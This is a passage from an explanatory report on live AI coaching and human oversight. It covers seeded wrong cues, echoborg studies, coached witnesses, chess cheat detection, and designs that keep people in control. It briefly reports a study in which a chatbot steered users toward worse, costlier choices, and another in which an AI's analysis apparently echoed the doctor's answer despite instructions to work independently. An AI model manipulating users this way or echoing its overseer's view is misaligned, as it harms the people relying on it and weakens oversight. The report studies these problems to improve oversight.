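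Comparison with the no-AI group is a better way to measure the chatbot's influence. That group solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. The wrong answers therefore lowered their score by about 14 percentage points overall. If people did as well as the no-AI group on puzzles where they didn't consult the chatbot, the wrong answers lowered their score by about 27 points on puzzles where they did. This effect is large, though much smaller than one would infer from the follow rate.

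Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their combined data, people who consulted a faulty chatbot gave its answer 73 percent of the time, and Shaw and Nave classify these cases as surrender. Some of these people may have thought about the puzzle, reached the usual wrong answer themselves and then found that the chatbot gave the same one. The classification has the same problem as the trader's 393 approvals. The comparison with the no-AI group is stronger evidence.

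The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Each person also did one puzzle, placed at random, without the chatbot, which amounts to a withheld-cue test. On that puzzle, 33 percent answered correctly under time pressure and 47 percent without it. The time limit made no clear difference to how well people told good advice from bad, since they followed 72 percent of faulty answers with it and 75 percent without. In the combined data, people under time pressure rejected the faulty answer and solved the puzzle in only 6 percent of cases, while in another 14 percent they rejected it but were still wrong. A negotiator who realises that "Offer 120" is a mistake could likewise say something just as bad, so an auditor should record what people do after they reject a cue.

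In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of faulty answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, but still followed most of them. They also followed 92 percent of correct answers, compared with 88 percent in the control group. Because both figures improved, the participants must have become better at telling the answers apart, and not just more suspicious. If we treat each group's figures as one person's, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

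Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had misled them. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 percent versus 65 percent), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong about a puzzle. An auditor who asks staff how sure they were of a decision will therefore learn little about whether a bad cue influenced them.

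Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. In another study, of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations significantly worsened their choices when they came with explanations that were limited but easy to understand. A wrong cue may be easier to reject without an explanation, so an auditor should give seeded cues the same kind of explanation that real ones have.

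None of these experiments reproduces live coaching. The puzzle solvers had to ask for advice, whereas a live coach gives it through an earpiece without being asked. People also get far more practice at finding errors from a chatbot that is wrong half the time than from a coach that is wrong 2 percent of the time.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport security has used seeded errors in everyday work for years. At many airports, software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. Real bombs are so rare that screeners, the officers who inspect the images, would otherwise hardly ever learn whether they could spot one. Rarity also makes people miss more threats, because they become less inclined to report one. The projected images make threats more common and give screeners regular feedback.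 At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of projected threats. This is much better than the puzzle solvers did, but it may overstate how well the screeners would detect real threats, because some projected images look fake. A gun might pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and after a correction for how the researchers chose them, 34 percent appeared to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation. The figure was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those in bags.

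Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws could score well without getting better at finding bombs. Coached staff could likewise learn to spot seeded cues if these arrived slightly late or always contained round numbers. An auditor can guard against this by basing seeded cues on real faults, sending them through the same software as ordinary cues, and asking a few experienced users whether they can tell which are false.

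The 88 percent figure also comes from screeners who know that projected threats may appear at any time. This doesn't distort the figure much at airports, because the projection never stops and screeners are tested under their normal working conditions. A firm that seeds wrong cues for only one month measures how alert its staff are during that month, and they may well catch fewer wrong cues after the audit ends.

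### Choosing which errors to seed

A seeded cue is useful only if the person's own information should change what they do. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make a more general point about human review. They define "boundary regret" as the loss from keeping the model's original choice of action once the person's information is known, and prove that the value of consulting the person equals the average of this loss. If the person's knowledge never changes which action is best, it has no value for the decision, however much it improves the prediction.

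Suppose a model estimates a 30 percent chance that a patient has a lung condition, and a radiologist's reading raises it to 70 percent. If treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one untreated are each worth one point, the reading changes the best action from not treating to treating. The expected score is now 0.7 for treating and 0.3 for not treating, so ignoring the radiologist would lower the expected score by 0.4. If leaving a healthy patient untreated is worth five points instead, not treating scores 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and is still better, so the reading doesn't change the decision even though it is just as informative.

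Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. They gave correct negatives five times the weight of correct positives. In 97 percent of the cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most, the radiologist's reading would not have changed the best action.

For the purchasing manager, "Offer 120" is a good seed if the supplier has just asked for 114, but a poor one if the ideal offer was 119, because a sensible person might let it pass. For each seed, the auditor should record which fact the person has, which action that fact calls for, and how much harm the wrong action would do. A person who catches every absurd price may still miss an unfavourable delivery term, so it helps to report the detection rate separately for each type of error.

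Researchers studying unfair cues must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, nobody can measure how well people detect unfairness. A person's detection rate may also depend on what they think their employer wants. EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A salesperson who catches every cue that would lose the company money might still follow all those that would mislead a customer.

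### Seeding without doing harm

Projecting an image of a bomb onto a bag's X-ray is safe because the bag contains no bomb. Software can make drafted orders nearly as safe by intercepting any seeded order that the trader approves before it reaches the market. The firm should test the interception first and add a hard block in case it fails. After intercepting an order, the software should immediately tell the trader and provide the correct draft, since a missed trade can also cost money. The same approach works for written customer support, where the software can hold a seeded reply instead of sending it.

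Nothing can intercept a sentence once a manager says it aloud, so most seeded cues for spoken negotiation belong in rehearsals, with a colleague or an actor playing the supplier. People are likely to be more careful in a rehearsal than late in an afternoon of real calls, so the results may overstate their control. On real calls, a company could seed small errors that cost only itself, such as an offer to pay a little sooner than usual, if it is willing to honour them. It should not seed false claims about a product, because the customer hasn't agreed to take part in a test. It also should not seed an unfair rejection of a real job applicant when an invented application would serve the same purpose.

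The staff need protection as well. Shaw and Nave obtained their participants' informed consent and explained the experiment to them afterwards. An employer can tell staff that some cues will be false and roughly how many, without saying when they will appear, and can explain what will happen to the results. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, among the options for checking that human review is meaningful. Poor scores should lead to training or a change in the software. If people lose pay for each false cue they miss, they have reason to reject anything doubtful, which changes their response bias without making them better at noticing errors. Seeded cues also need a permanent label in the logs, or someone may use them to train the next version of the coach.

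*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places checklists and testing people with real errors at opposite ends of a range. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff have been warned about automation bias or that a stop button exists, but neither shows that anyone would catch an error. Testing people with real errors does show this, but it takes more time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another job. The paper suggests testing where the checklist leaves doubt. It leaves open how often to repeat the test and whether a new version of the software should trigger one. For live coaching it probably should, because a new model may make different mistakes from those the staff have learned to catch.

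## Telling from outside that someone is being coached

An auditor can plant a wrong cue and read the logs afterwards, but a supplier on a call, a recruiter or a judge has only the other person's words, voice, face and pauses to go by. Psychologists began testing how much these reveal decades before AI coaching existed, by having one person speak another's words.

### Speaking another person's words

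In the late 1970s Stanley Milgram, the psychologist best known for his obedience experiments, had people repeat words as they heard them through an earpiece. Practised speakers can do this with a lag of a few hundred milliseconds. Milgram called the combination of one person's body and another's words a "cyranoid", after Edmond Rostand's character Cyrano de Bergerac, who gives a handsome but tongue-tied nobleman lines for courting Roxane.

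In one pilot study, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who spoke words supplied by Milgram. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports that none of the teachers noticed. The evidence is thin because Milgram never formally published the work and described it mainly in a talk recorded a few months before he died in 1984.

*Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) reports replications of two of the pilot studies. Adults spoke through children and children spoke through adults. The people who talked to them did not know about the arrangement and reliably failed to notice it. They also adjusted what they said to suit the person they could see, which may help maintain the illusion by making them less likely to ask a question that would expose the mismatch.

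### Speaking a chatbot's words

Corti and Gillespie then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". In three experiments, participants had ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, either through text on a screen or through a woman who sat facing them and spoke its words. The participants were told different things each time:

| What participants were told | What the researchers counted | Text | In person |
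|---|---|---|---|
| One of your two partners is a chatbot | Correctly picked the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Your partner is either using a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot | Thought the partner was imitating one | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| This is a study of how strangers talk | Said they had talked to a computer or robot | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The third experiment is the closest to an ordinary negotiation or interview, because the participants had no reason to suspect a machine. Of the 20 who met a person, only three thought of a computer, but 15 suspected that the speaker was acting or giving scripted answers. They noticed something wrong with the words and attributed it to the speaker. Three guessed that the study was about how people talk to someone with a disability such as autism.

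These figures don't give a false-alarm rate. Nobody in the third experiment talked to a stranger who was choosing their own words, so we can't tell how many participants would have called such a person scripted.

By design, the speakers said only the words they received. They controlled their facial expressions, gestures and much of their tone, so they could shake their heads as they said "no". They had less control over timing, because they couldn't speak until a researcher in the next room had typed the participant's words into the chatbot and begun reading them its reply. In the ten recordings that Corti and Gillespie timed, the average silence was between four and six seconds, depending on the experiment and the chatbot.

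Both giveaways have since become much weaker. The chatbots of 2015 tended to respond to one phrase at a time and lose track of the conversation, which current language models seldom do, and voice systems now respond much faster. The first experiment gives some idea of the effect of better words. Participants rated the chatbot's humanness at 2.1 out of 10 in text and 4.1 when a person spoke its words. Having someone else speak the real human's words hardly affected how human they seemed, with ratings of 8.8 in text and 8.2 when spoken, a difference small enough to be chance.

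A coached negotiator also has more freedom than these speakers had. A manager who hears "Offer 120" still chooses the wording and the moment and makes the small talk, so the supplier has less to notice. Counterparts today would probably detect less than the participants did in 2015, though these experiments can't show how much less.

### The witness in smart glasses

In January 2026 the High Court in London caught a witness receiving live help. The judgment, *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), is about who owned a small property company. One of the claimants, Laimonas Jakstys, gave evidence through an interpreter, and from the start he paused after each translated question before replying.

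After several questions, the opposing barrister said she could hear interference coming from around the witness, Jakstys. The interpreter sitting beside him could hear it too. Jakstys turned out to be wearing smart glasses, and the judge told him to take them off. A few questions later, a voice began speaking out loud from the phone in his jacket.

Jakstys denied using the glasses to get answers and said he thought ChatGPT had caused the voice. The judge did not believe this. The phone's call log showed repeated calls that day to a contact named "abra kadabra", the last at 13:27, three minutes before Jakstys began giving evidence. Jakstys said the contact was a taxi driver. The judge found that the last call had continued through the glasses during the questioning and that someone was coaching the witness. The coach was therefore a person, not an AI, though the judge did not need to identify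 them.

Jakstys's pauses were the first thing to seem odd, but they continued after the glasses came off. He still asked for questions to be repeated and said he couldn't remember, and the judge concluded that he often did not know what his reply should be. A second witness on the same side, Donatas Bubnelis, also asked for questions to be repeated and answered in what the judge called mini speeches. The judge found the two men's manner similar, but thought Bubnelis was using the translation time to compose his replies. Someone judging only by pauses and rehearsed answers would have struggled to tell which of the two was being coached.

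The judge rejected all of Jakstys's evidence, in large part but not only because of the coaching. His written statements were full of arguments that other people had prepared, he had signed documents in English while maintaining that he couldn't read the language, and he had not properly carried out his duty to disclose documents. His side lost, and the judge held that the builder Liudas Prusinskis owned the company, according to Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited*.

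### The witness who rehearsed with AI

In the Court of Appeal case *R v FGD* (2026), a witness used AI before giving evidence, but not during it. The law firm Bristows, in *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), calls the decision the first appellate authority on AI-generated coaching in criminal cases.

The complainant in a rape trial, who was the only prosecution witness, had asked an AI for help preparing for court. The AI summarised their account and wrote 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The documents came to light by accident. The complainant had produced phone records to settle a dispute about where they had been that night, and the trial judge ordered a download of the whole phone. After reading the documents, the judge decided a fair trial was impossible and halted the case.

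On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial. It accepted that the documents were a form of coaching, which English law forbids whatever the means, and said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI. But the complainant's main account was a police interview recorded years before they turned to AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The advice was also in writing, so a jury could compare every suggested answer with what the complainant said, whereas ordinary coaching happens in private.

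The ruling doesn't address live AI prompting of a witness. Its reasoning suggests that much would depend on whether the software kept a record of its cues. If nobody saved them, the jury would have nothing to compare with the testimony.

In both cases the proof came from a phone. Chess officials often have no such evidence and have to work out from the moves alone whether a player had help.

### How chess officials measure suspicion

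Honest chess players often choose the engine's top move, because in many positions the best move is obvious. Kenneth Regan designed the main system for judging when a player agrees with an engine too often. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives expected rates of agreement with the engine Stockfish 16 of about 39 percent of moves for a player rated 1400, about 50 percent for one rated 2100, and about 61 percent for one rated 2800. An official who judged players only by how often they matched the engine would therefore end up accusing the best ones.

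The system therefore measures how far a player exceeds what is normal for their rating. The result is a z-score:

z = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of chance variation. For 100 moves by a player rated 2100, the expected number of matches is 50 and the standard deviation is about 5, the same as for heads in 100 coin flips. A player with 65 matches has a z-score of 3, which an honest player reaches about one time in 750.

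This simple calculation is only a first screening. In the full test, the software estimates how likely a player of that rating was to choose each possible move in the positions they faced, a process that takes hours per game. A high screening score often falls back to normal in the full test because the player had more positions than usual with one obvious move. The full test also measures how often the player chose a move equal in value to the engine's first choice, and how much value their other moves lost.

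FIDE, the international chess federation, sets the thresholds in its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024). A score above 5.00 in games played in person, or 4.25 online, creates a presumption of cheating. If the federation brings a case, the player has to prove their innocence. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence, such as a video recording. An honest player would exceed 5.00 by chance about once in 3.5 million times and 4.25 about once in 100,000.

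These thresholds are high because officials test a great many people. A score of 4 occurs by chance about once in 31,574 times, according to the slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. Regan says that prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three honest results a year would reach that score.

The share of accused players who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person and about one in 50 online. Suppose officials accused everyone with a score above 4. Among 100,000 in-person results, with one cheat in 10,000, there would be ten cheats, and about three innocent players would score above 4. If the test caught all ten cheats, about a quarter of the accused would be innocent. If it caught only two, more than half would be. Among 100,000 online results, there would be 2,000 cheats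 and still only about three innocent players with scores above 4, so the same score would be much stronger evidence of cheating.

Even experts can mistake an unlikely result for proof of cheating. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, publicly insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura had cheated after Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz games. Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, cite a later analysis, co-written by Polson, that put the probability of Nakamura's innocence at about 99.6 percent. Such a streak may be very unlikely in any given 46 games, but a strong player who plays thousands of games against weaker opponents has many chances to produce one.

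### Why a little help is hard to find

Suppose a player rated 2100 gets help on three of the 40 moves in each of nine games. Without help, the player would match the engine on about 180 of the 360 moves, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The player would have found about half of the 27 assisted moves anyway, so the help adds only 13 or 14 matches and the z-score is about 1.4. Even if the player would have missed all 27, the z-score would be 2.8, far below the threshold of 5.00. If the player got help on half of the moves, the z-score would be about 9.5.

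Turk and Polson found a similar pattern with a different test, of whether a player's accuracy rises just after the position becomes difficult. They simulated matches of 40 games with 40 moves each, and gave the cheats help on a fixed number of moves per game. The test detected almost no cheats who had help on five or fewer moves per game. It detected 15 percent of those who had help on eight moves, 79 percent on 12 and nearly all on 20. In a related simulation, it raised no false alarms in 400 honest matches. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers generated the assisted moves with the same pattern that the test is designed to detect.

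In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) found that a handful of assisted moves considerably raised a player's average score in games between engines. The help that matters most to the opponent can therefore be too rare to detect statistically. The same is probably true of a negotiation in which one cue from the AI sets the price and the negotiator handles everything else alone.

A single game also provides little evidence of coaching. Given one assisted game and one honest game, Turk and Polson's test could pick the assisted one 78 percent of the time when half of its moves were assisted, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test became reliable only with evidence from many games, but most recruiters see a candidate for an hour.

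### Delay and scripted phrasing in interviews

Recruiters have much less evidence to work with than chess officials. Candidates have no rating that predicts how good their answers should be, and a question such as "Tell me about a difficult colleague" has no best answer to compare theirs with. A recruiter can type the question into a chatbot and look for similarities, but many honest candidates rehearse with the same chatbots. The Court of Appeal mentions interview preparation as a common use of AI. Courts forbid witnesses to rehearse their evidence this way, but most employers would expect serious candidates to prepare.

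A delay before answering is an unreliable sign of coaching. Coached people take about two seconds to start answering, but honest candidates also pause because interview questions are harder than small talk, or because they are nervous, have a poor connection or are working in a second language. A recruiter who treats two seconds of silence as suspicious will suspect many people who are just thinking.

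Comparing pauses within one interview may be more useful. A candidate who waits for a cue every time would be about as slow to answer "Where did you work last year?" as to explain a difficult piece of code, while most people answer the first question at once. The comparison makes sense in principle, but none of the experiments described here tested it, and it would miss anyone who used the coach only for the hard questions.

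Scripted phrasing isn't conclusive either. Most of the people who met an echoborg noticed it, but they were listening to a weak chatbot's exact words. Practising also makes a candidate's answers fluent and well organised. The High Court found that Jakstys was still sticking to a script when he no longer had his glasses, and in one answer he launched into a prepared story that the call log contradicted. If anything, an answer that doesn't fit the question suggests preparation more than live coaching, because a live coach can hear the question.

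An unexpected follow-up question is a weaker test than it used to be, because the coaching software picks it up too and can draft an answer in a second or so. Questions about details of the candidate's own past work are better, because the software may not have the answer and the recruiter can check it with a former employer. These questions show whether the candidate knows what they claim to know, which may be what the employer most needs to find out, but they don't reveal whether the candidate had help.

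### How many honest candidates would be accused

Suppose a company interviews 1,000 people by video, and its recruiters look for long pauses and scripted answers. They suspect 60 percent of the coached candidates and 10 percent of the honest ones. Both rates are invented for this example because the echoborg studies don't provide them, and real recruiters could do better or worse.

| Share of candidates who are coached | Coached and suspected | Honest and suspected | Share of suspects who are honest |
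|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 89% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 28% |

If 100 of 1,000 candidates are coached, the company suspects 150 people, 90 of whom did nothing wrong, and misses 40 of those who had help. In general, honest suspects outnumber coached ones whenever the share of coached candidates is below *f*/(*f* + *d*), where *f* is the fraction of honest candidates the company suspects and *d* is the fraction of coached candidates it suspects. Here *f* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14 percent.

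If one candidate in ten is coached, the recruiters could wrongly suspect at most about one honest candidate in 135 for nine out of ten of their suspicions to be correct. They are unlikely to achieve that by listening for pauses.

Requiring two signs instead of one helps less than it seems to, because long pauses and scripted answers are probably not independent. If they were, and each had the rates above, requiring both would leave 36 coached suspects and only nine honest ones. But a nervous candidate who has rehearsed carefully may pause to remember an answer and then recite it. The honest people still under suspicion could include many who are speaking a second language or have a speech impairment, and rejecting them would be unfair and possibly unlawful.

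The table also shows why employers' impressions are a poor guide to how common coaching is. As the true share of coached candidates rises from 2 to 30 percent, the share suspected rises only from 11 to 25 percent. A survey that asks employers how often they suspect coaching would therefore largely measure how suspicious they are. To estimate the true share, researchers would need to measure how often recruiters are wrong, for example by having them assess mock interviews in which some candidates have a coach.

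A suspicion that is wrong more often than not can still be useful if acting on it does little harm. The company could ask all 150 suspected candidates to repeat part of the interview in person, with the same kind of questions. The 90 honest candidates would spend a few hours on this and perhaps need a train fare, which the company could pay. If the company rejected them outright, they would lose the job and might never find out why.

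## Arranging the work so that the person keeps control

An employer whose negotiators mostly relay the AI's cues can change the work so that the negotiators regain control of what they say. Or it can admit that software makes some of the decisions and oversee those by other means, such as spending limits and later review. Either course is defensible, but it is much harder to defend calling an action a human decision when the person had no time to make one.

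### When to restore control and when to move oversight

The right choice differs from one action to the next, even within a single call. It depends on whether the person knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, whether they have time to use it, and whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

| What the person knows | Time and reversibility | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Something the AI lacks | Enough time to use it | Restore the person's control |
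| Something the AI lacks | Too little time | Adjourn, or settle the matter before the meeting |
| Nothing the AI lacks | Someone can undo the action | Treat it as automated, with limits and a later review |
| Nothing the AI lacks | Nobody can undo the action | Set a limit at which the company could bear the worst result, or keep the AI out of the decision |

A supplier's delivery promise usually belongs in the first two rows, because the purchasing manager knows the factory's schedule and the supplier's record. The choice between offering 110 or 111 against an asking price of 132 belongs in the third row, because the manager rarely knows anything that makes one figure better and can withdraw an offer that was subject to a written order.

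Keeping a person in every decision by default can make results worse. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that adds new experiments automatically, found that people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 percent of cases without AI help and 57.5 percent with it, while the AI alone did so in 77.1 percent. But doctors in such trials work from case descriptions that the AI can also read, so they know little that the AI doesn't, unlike a manager who heard the supplier's real price.

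### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt a person's quick reaction to advice and make them think about it first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test of these designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and a short explanation. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

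When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the forcing groups and 49 percent for people with no AI. Forcing also reduced how often people followed the wrong suggestion, from 64 to 48 percent. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, however. Across all meals, the forcing groups were right 57 percent of the time and the other groups with AI 56 percent. Since the forcing groups did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply a gap of roughly five percentage points.

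Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, though the dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people in the forcing groups averaged 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, a difference small enough to be chance. A more worrying result is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an employer buys the coaching product that staff enjoy most, they could end up checking its advice less than they would check any other product's.

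Later tests have given mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who first answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but not clearly fewer than people who answered none. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely to judge the drafts correctly than the group without questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although these did not detectably reduce overreliance.

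An experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026) is closer to live coaching because the bad advice came during a conversation. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for instance towards a worse hotel at a higher price. People who got no warning went along with 71.7 percent of these attempts. A brief warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7 percent. Another group had to write a reply to the warning, and did not do detectably better than people who got no warning. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to correct for a biased AI.

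This is fairly good news for negotiators, because a warning such as "above asking price" fits into a pause on a call and a written reply doesn't. But the people who resisted the chatbot were no more aware of its manipulation than the others. Someone who obeys every warning may be relaying the monitor's output instead of the coach's. *AI Watchdog* therefore recommends independent audits of the monitor as well.

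### Giving the person time and a point of comparison

The employer can start by having the coach give status cues instead of commands. For example, it might display "They asked 114; your limit is 125" instead of "Offer 120". Wrong status cues did less harm than wrong commands in the icing experiment with pilots. However, the manager will pause longer to work out a figure, and an inexperienced buyer may choose a poor one.

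In a commit-first procedure, the manager makes a judgement before seeing the cue and can then compare the two. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. Less agreement is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who had already read customers' reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing an AI summary. Similarly, most players in the trading game stuck to their drafts despite the Coach's comments.

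The procedure also needs time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned recommendation. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot at different stages. Their average scores, based mainly on the number of valid arguments, were as follows:

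| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Starting alone hurt people who were short of time and seemed to help those who had plenty. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but any single difference among the 30-minute groups could be due to chance. If the pattern holds for negotiation, managers should commit to their key terms before the meeting.

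Even when there is time to answer before consulting the AI, doing so may lead to worse decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases. Doctors who consulted an AI from the start scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did 8.9 percent better. There were also signs that the AI's analysis followed the doctor's answer, although it had been instructed to work independently. A manager should therefore not tell the coach their target price before it has suggested its own, because agreement means little if the coach has already seen the manager's target.

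The manager can also set some limits before the meeting, when not under pressure: a highest price if buying or a lowest if selling, claims not to make (such as an invented rival bid), and topics that always require a pause. None of these experiments tested such limits in a coached negotiation. Limits can also be too rigid. For example, a ceiling of 125 a unit rules out paying 126 with free delivery, even if the delivery is worth 3 a unit. Someone outside the call, rather than the manager, should have the authority to raise the ceiling, so that the manager can't give way to pressure from the supplier or the coach.

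The right to adjourn is useful if managers can use it without losing a bonus for closing quickly. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who worked alone until the final third scored 3.9 points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, while those who began with the chatbot scored only 0.7 points higher with the extra time. Managers should therefore switch the coach off for the first part of a break. However, the supplier may withdraw an offer during the break or take it as a sign of doubt.

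With fewer cues, the manager could pay more attention to the ones that matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests in a row stop looking closely. A company could limit the coach to an agreed list of terms and accept that it will miss some opportunities. The screen should show which topics the coach isn't covering, so that the manager doesn't misread a lack of cues about them.

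Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI so that they can still judge its output. The support workers who kept their speed during software outages show that using AI doesn't always erode skill, but a company won't know whether its own staff have kept their skills unless it checks. It could turn off the coach on one call in ten, though results on those calls may be worse. The software should choose the calls at random, since managers would probably pick the easy ones.

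### Putting oversight elsewhere

An automatic limit is the most dependable safeguard for actions that the company treats as automated. If a hard block in the purchasing system is to protect the company from a spoken offer, the manager should say at the start that nothing is binding until the company issues a written order. The supplier may then hold back its best price until it has a firm commitment.

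Zhu and colleagues suggest running a veto window as a "draft-and-hold" queue. The queue would show a proposed deal with the reason for it, then send it unless someone stopped it in time. This could suit negotiation by email, but a pause in a phone call is too short for someone to review a draft. They warn that the benefit shrinks if people feel they must check everything. If each check takes 40 seconds and 120 drafts arrive in an hour, one person can read at most 90, and the other 30 go out unread. An offer also goes out if the person has left the room. For anything the company can't undo, a draft should instead lapse unless someone approves it.

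A second person can read the logs after the call, when they have time to compare the cues with the recording. They can then cancel an order before it becomes binding, or turn off a type of cue that keeps going wrong. If they spoke to the manager during the call, they would become another coach with the same two seconds to think. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer not benefit from the outputs they approve, which rules out anyone who earns a bonus on the deal. The company pays for the extra staff time, and each order takes perhaps a day longer.

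The employer should also settle who is responsible for what. Zhu and colleagues point out that when an AI makes a losing deal for someone, it is unclear whether to blame that person, the algorithm or its developers. A written policy could make the employer responsible for automated price cues within its limits, and the manager responsible for decisions reserved for them and for obvious mistakes they had time to notice. A contract could make the software vendor pay for specified faults. Neither would affect the supplier's right to hold the company to a binding agreement.

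### Telling the counterpart

Telling the supplier about the coach may make it easier for the manager to keep control. The manager can then openly ask for a minute to check a suggestion, and the supplier can help correct a price that the software transcribed wrongly. A supplier who only discovers the coach later may doubt everything else the manager said. The law may also require disclosure, because the software captures the supplier's voice, and California and several other US states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording.

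One argument against telling the supplier about the software is that negotiators don't normally reveal what advice they receive. A supplier who knows about it can also try to influence its advice, for example by repeating that "the market price is 140" in the hope that the model will use the figure. Or the supplier may decide that the manager is only passing on what the software says and ask for someone with authority. Zhu and colleagues hid the use of AI from the other players so that they would respond to the offers and not to the AI's involvement, so their experiment can't show how disclosure changes bargaining.

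Disclosure doesn't give the manager any more control, and the wrong wording could mislead people. The bank customers followed AI advice more closely when a banker passed it on, and they might have been just as reassured by being told "a person makes every decision". Between companies, a reasonable policy is to disclose that an AI is listening and advising, keep its cues private, and never deny using it. A tenant or job applicant usually has more to lose and less chance of spotting a mistake, so the employer should tell them which decisions the software is making in practice.

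### A supplier negotiation from start to finish

A manufacturer buys 20,000 brackets a year, and its purchasing manager has to agree a new price. The company treats price cues up to €125 as automated unless they exceed the supplier's asking price. The manager alone decides on any minimum volume, any delivery time over four weeks, and whether to accept the final deal.

The day before the call, the manager works for an hour without the coach and writes down a target of €115. The coach receives the ceiling but not the target. At the start of the call, the manager tells the supplier about the AI and says that any deal is subject to a written order.

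The supplier asks for €132. The manager hears the cue "Offer 110" in the earpiece and makes that offer. The supplier comes down to "one-fourteen", which the speech recogniser registers as 140, so the next cue is "Offer 120". The manager heard 114 but sees "Asking price: 140" on the screen, and asks the supplier to repeat the figure. Paying €120 instead of €114 would have cost the company an extra €120,000 a year.

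The supplier now offers the €114 price only if the company buys at least 20,000 brackets a year for two years. Without a minimum, the price is €117. Delivery takes six weeks either way. The coach marks both terms as the manager's decision and gives no cue. The manager asks for a 20-minute break.

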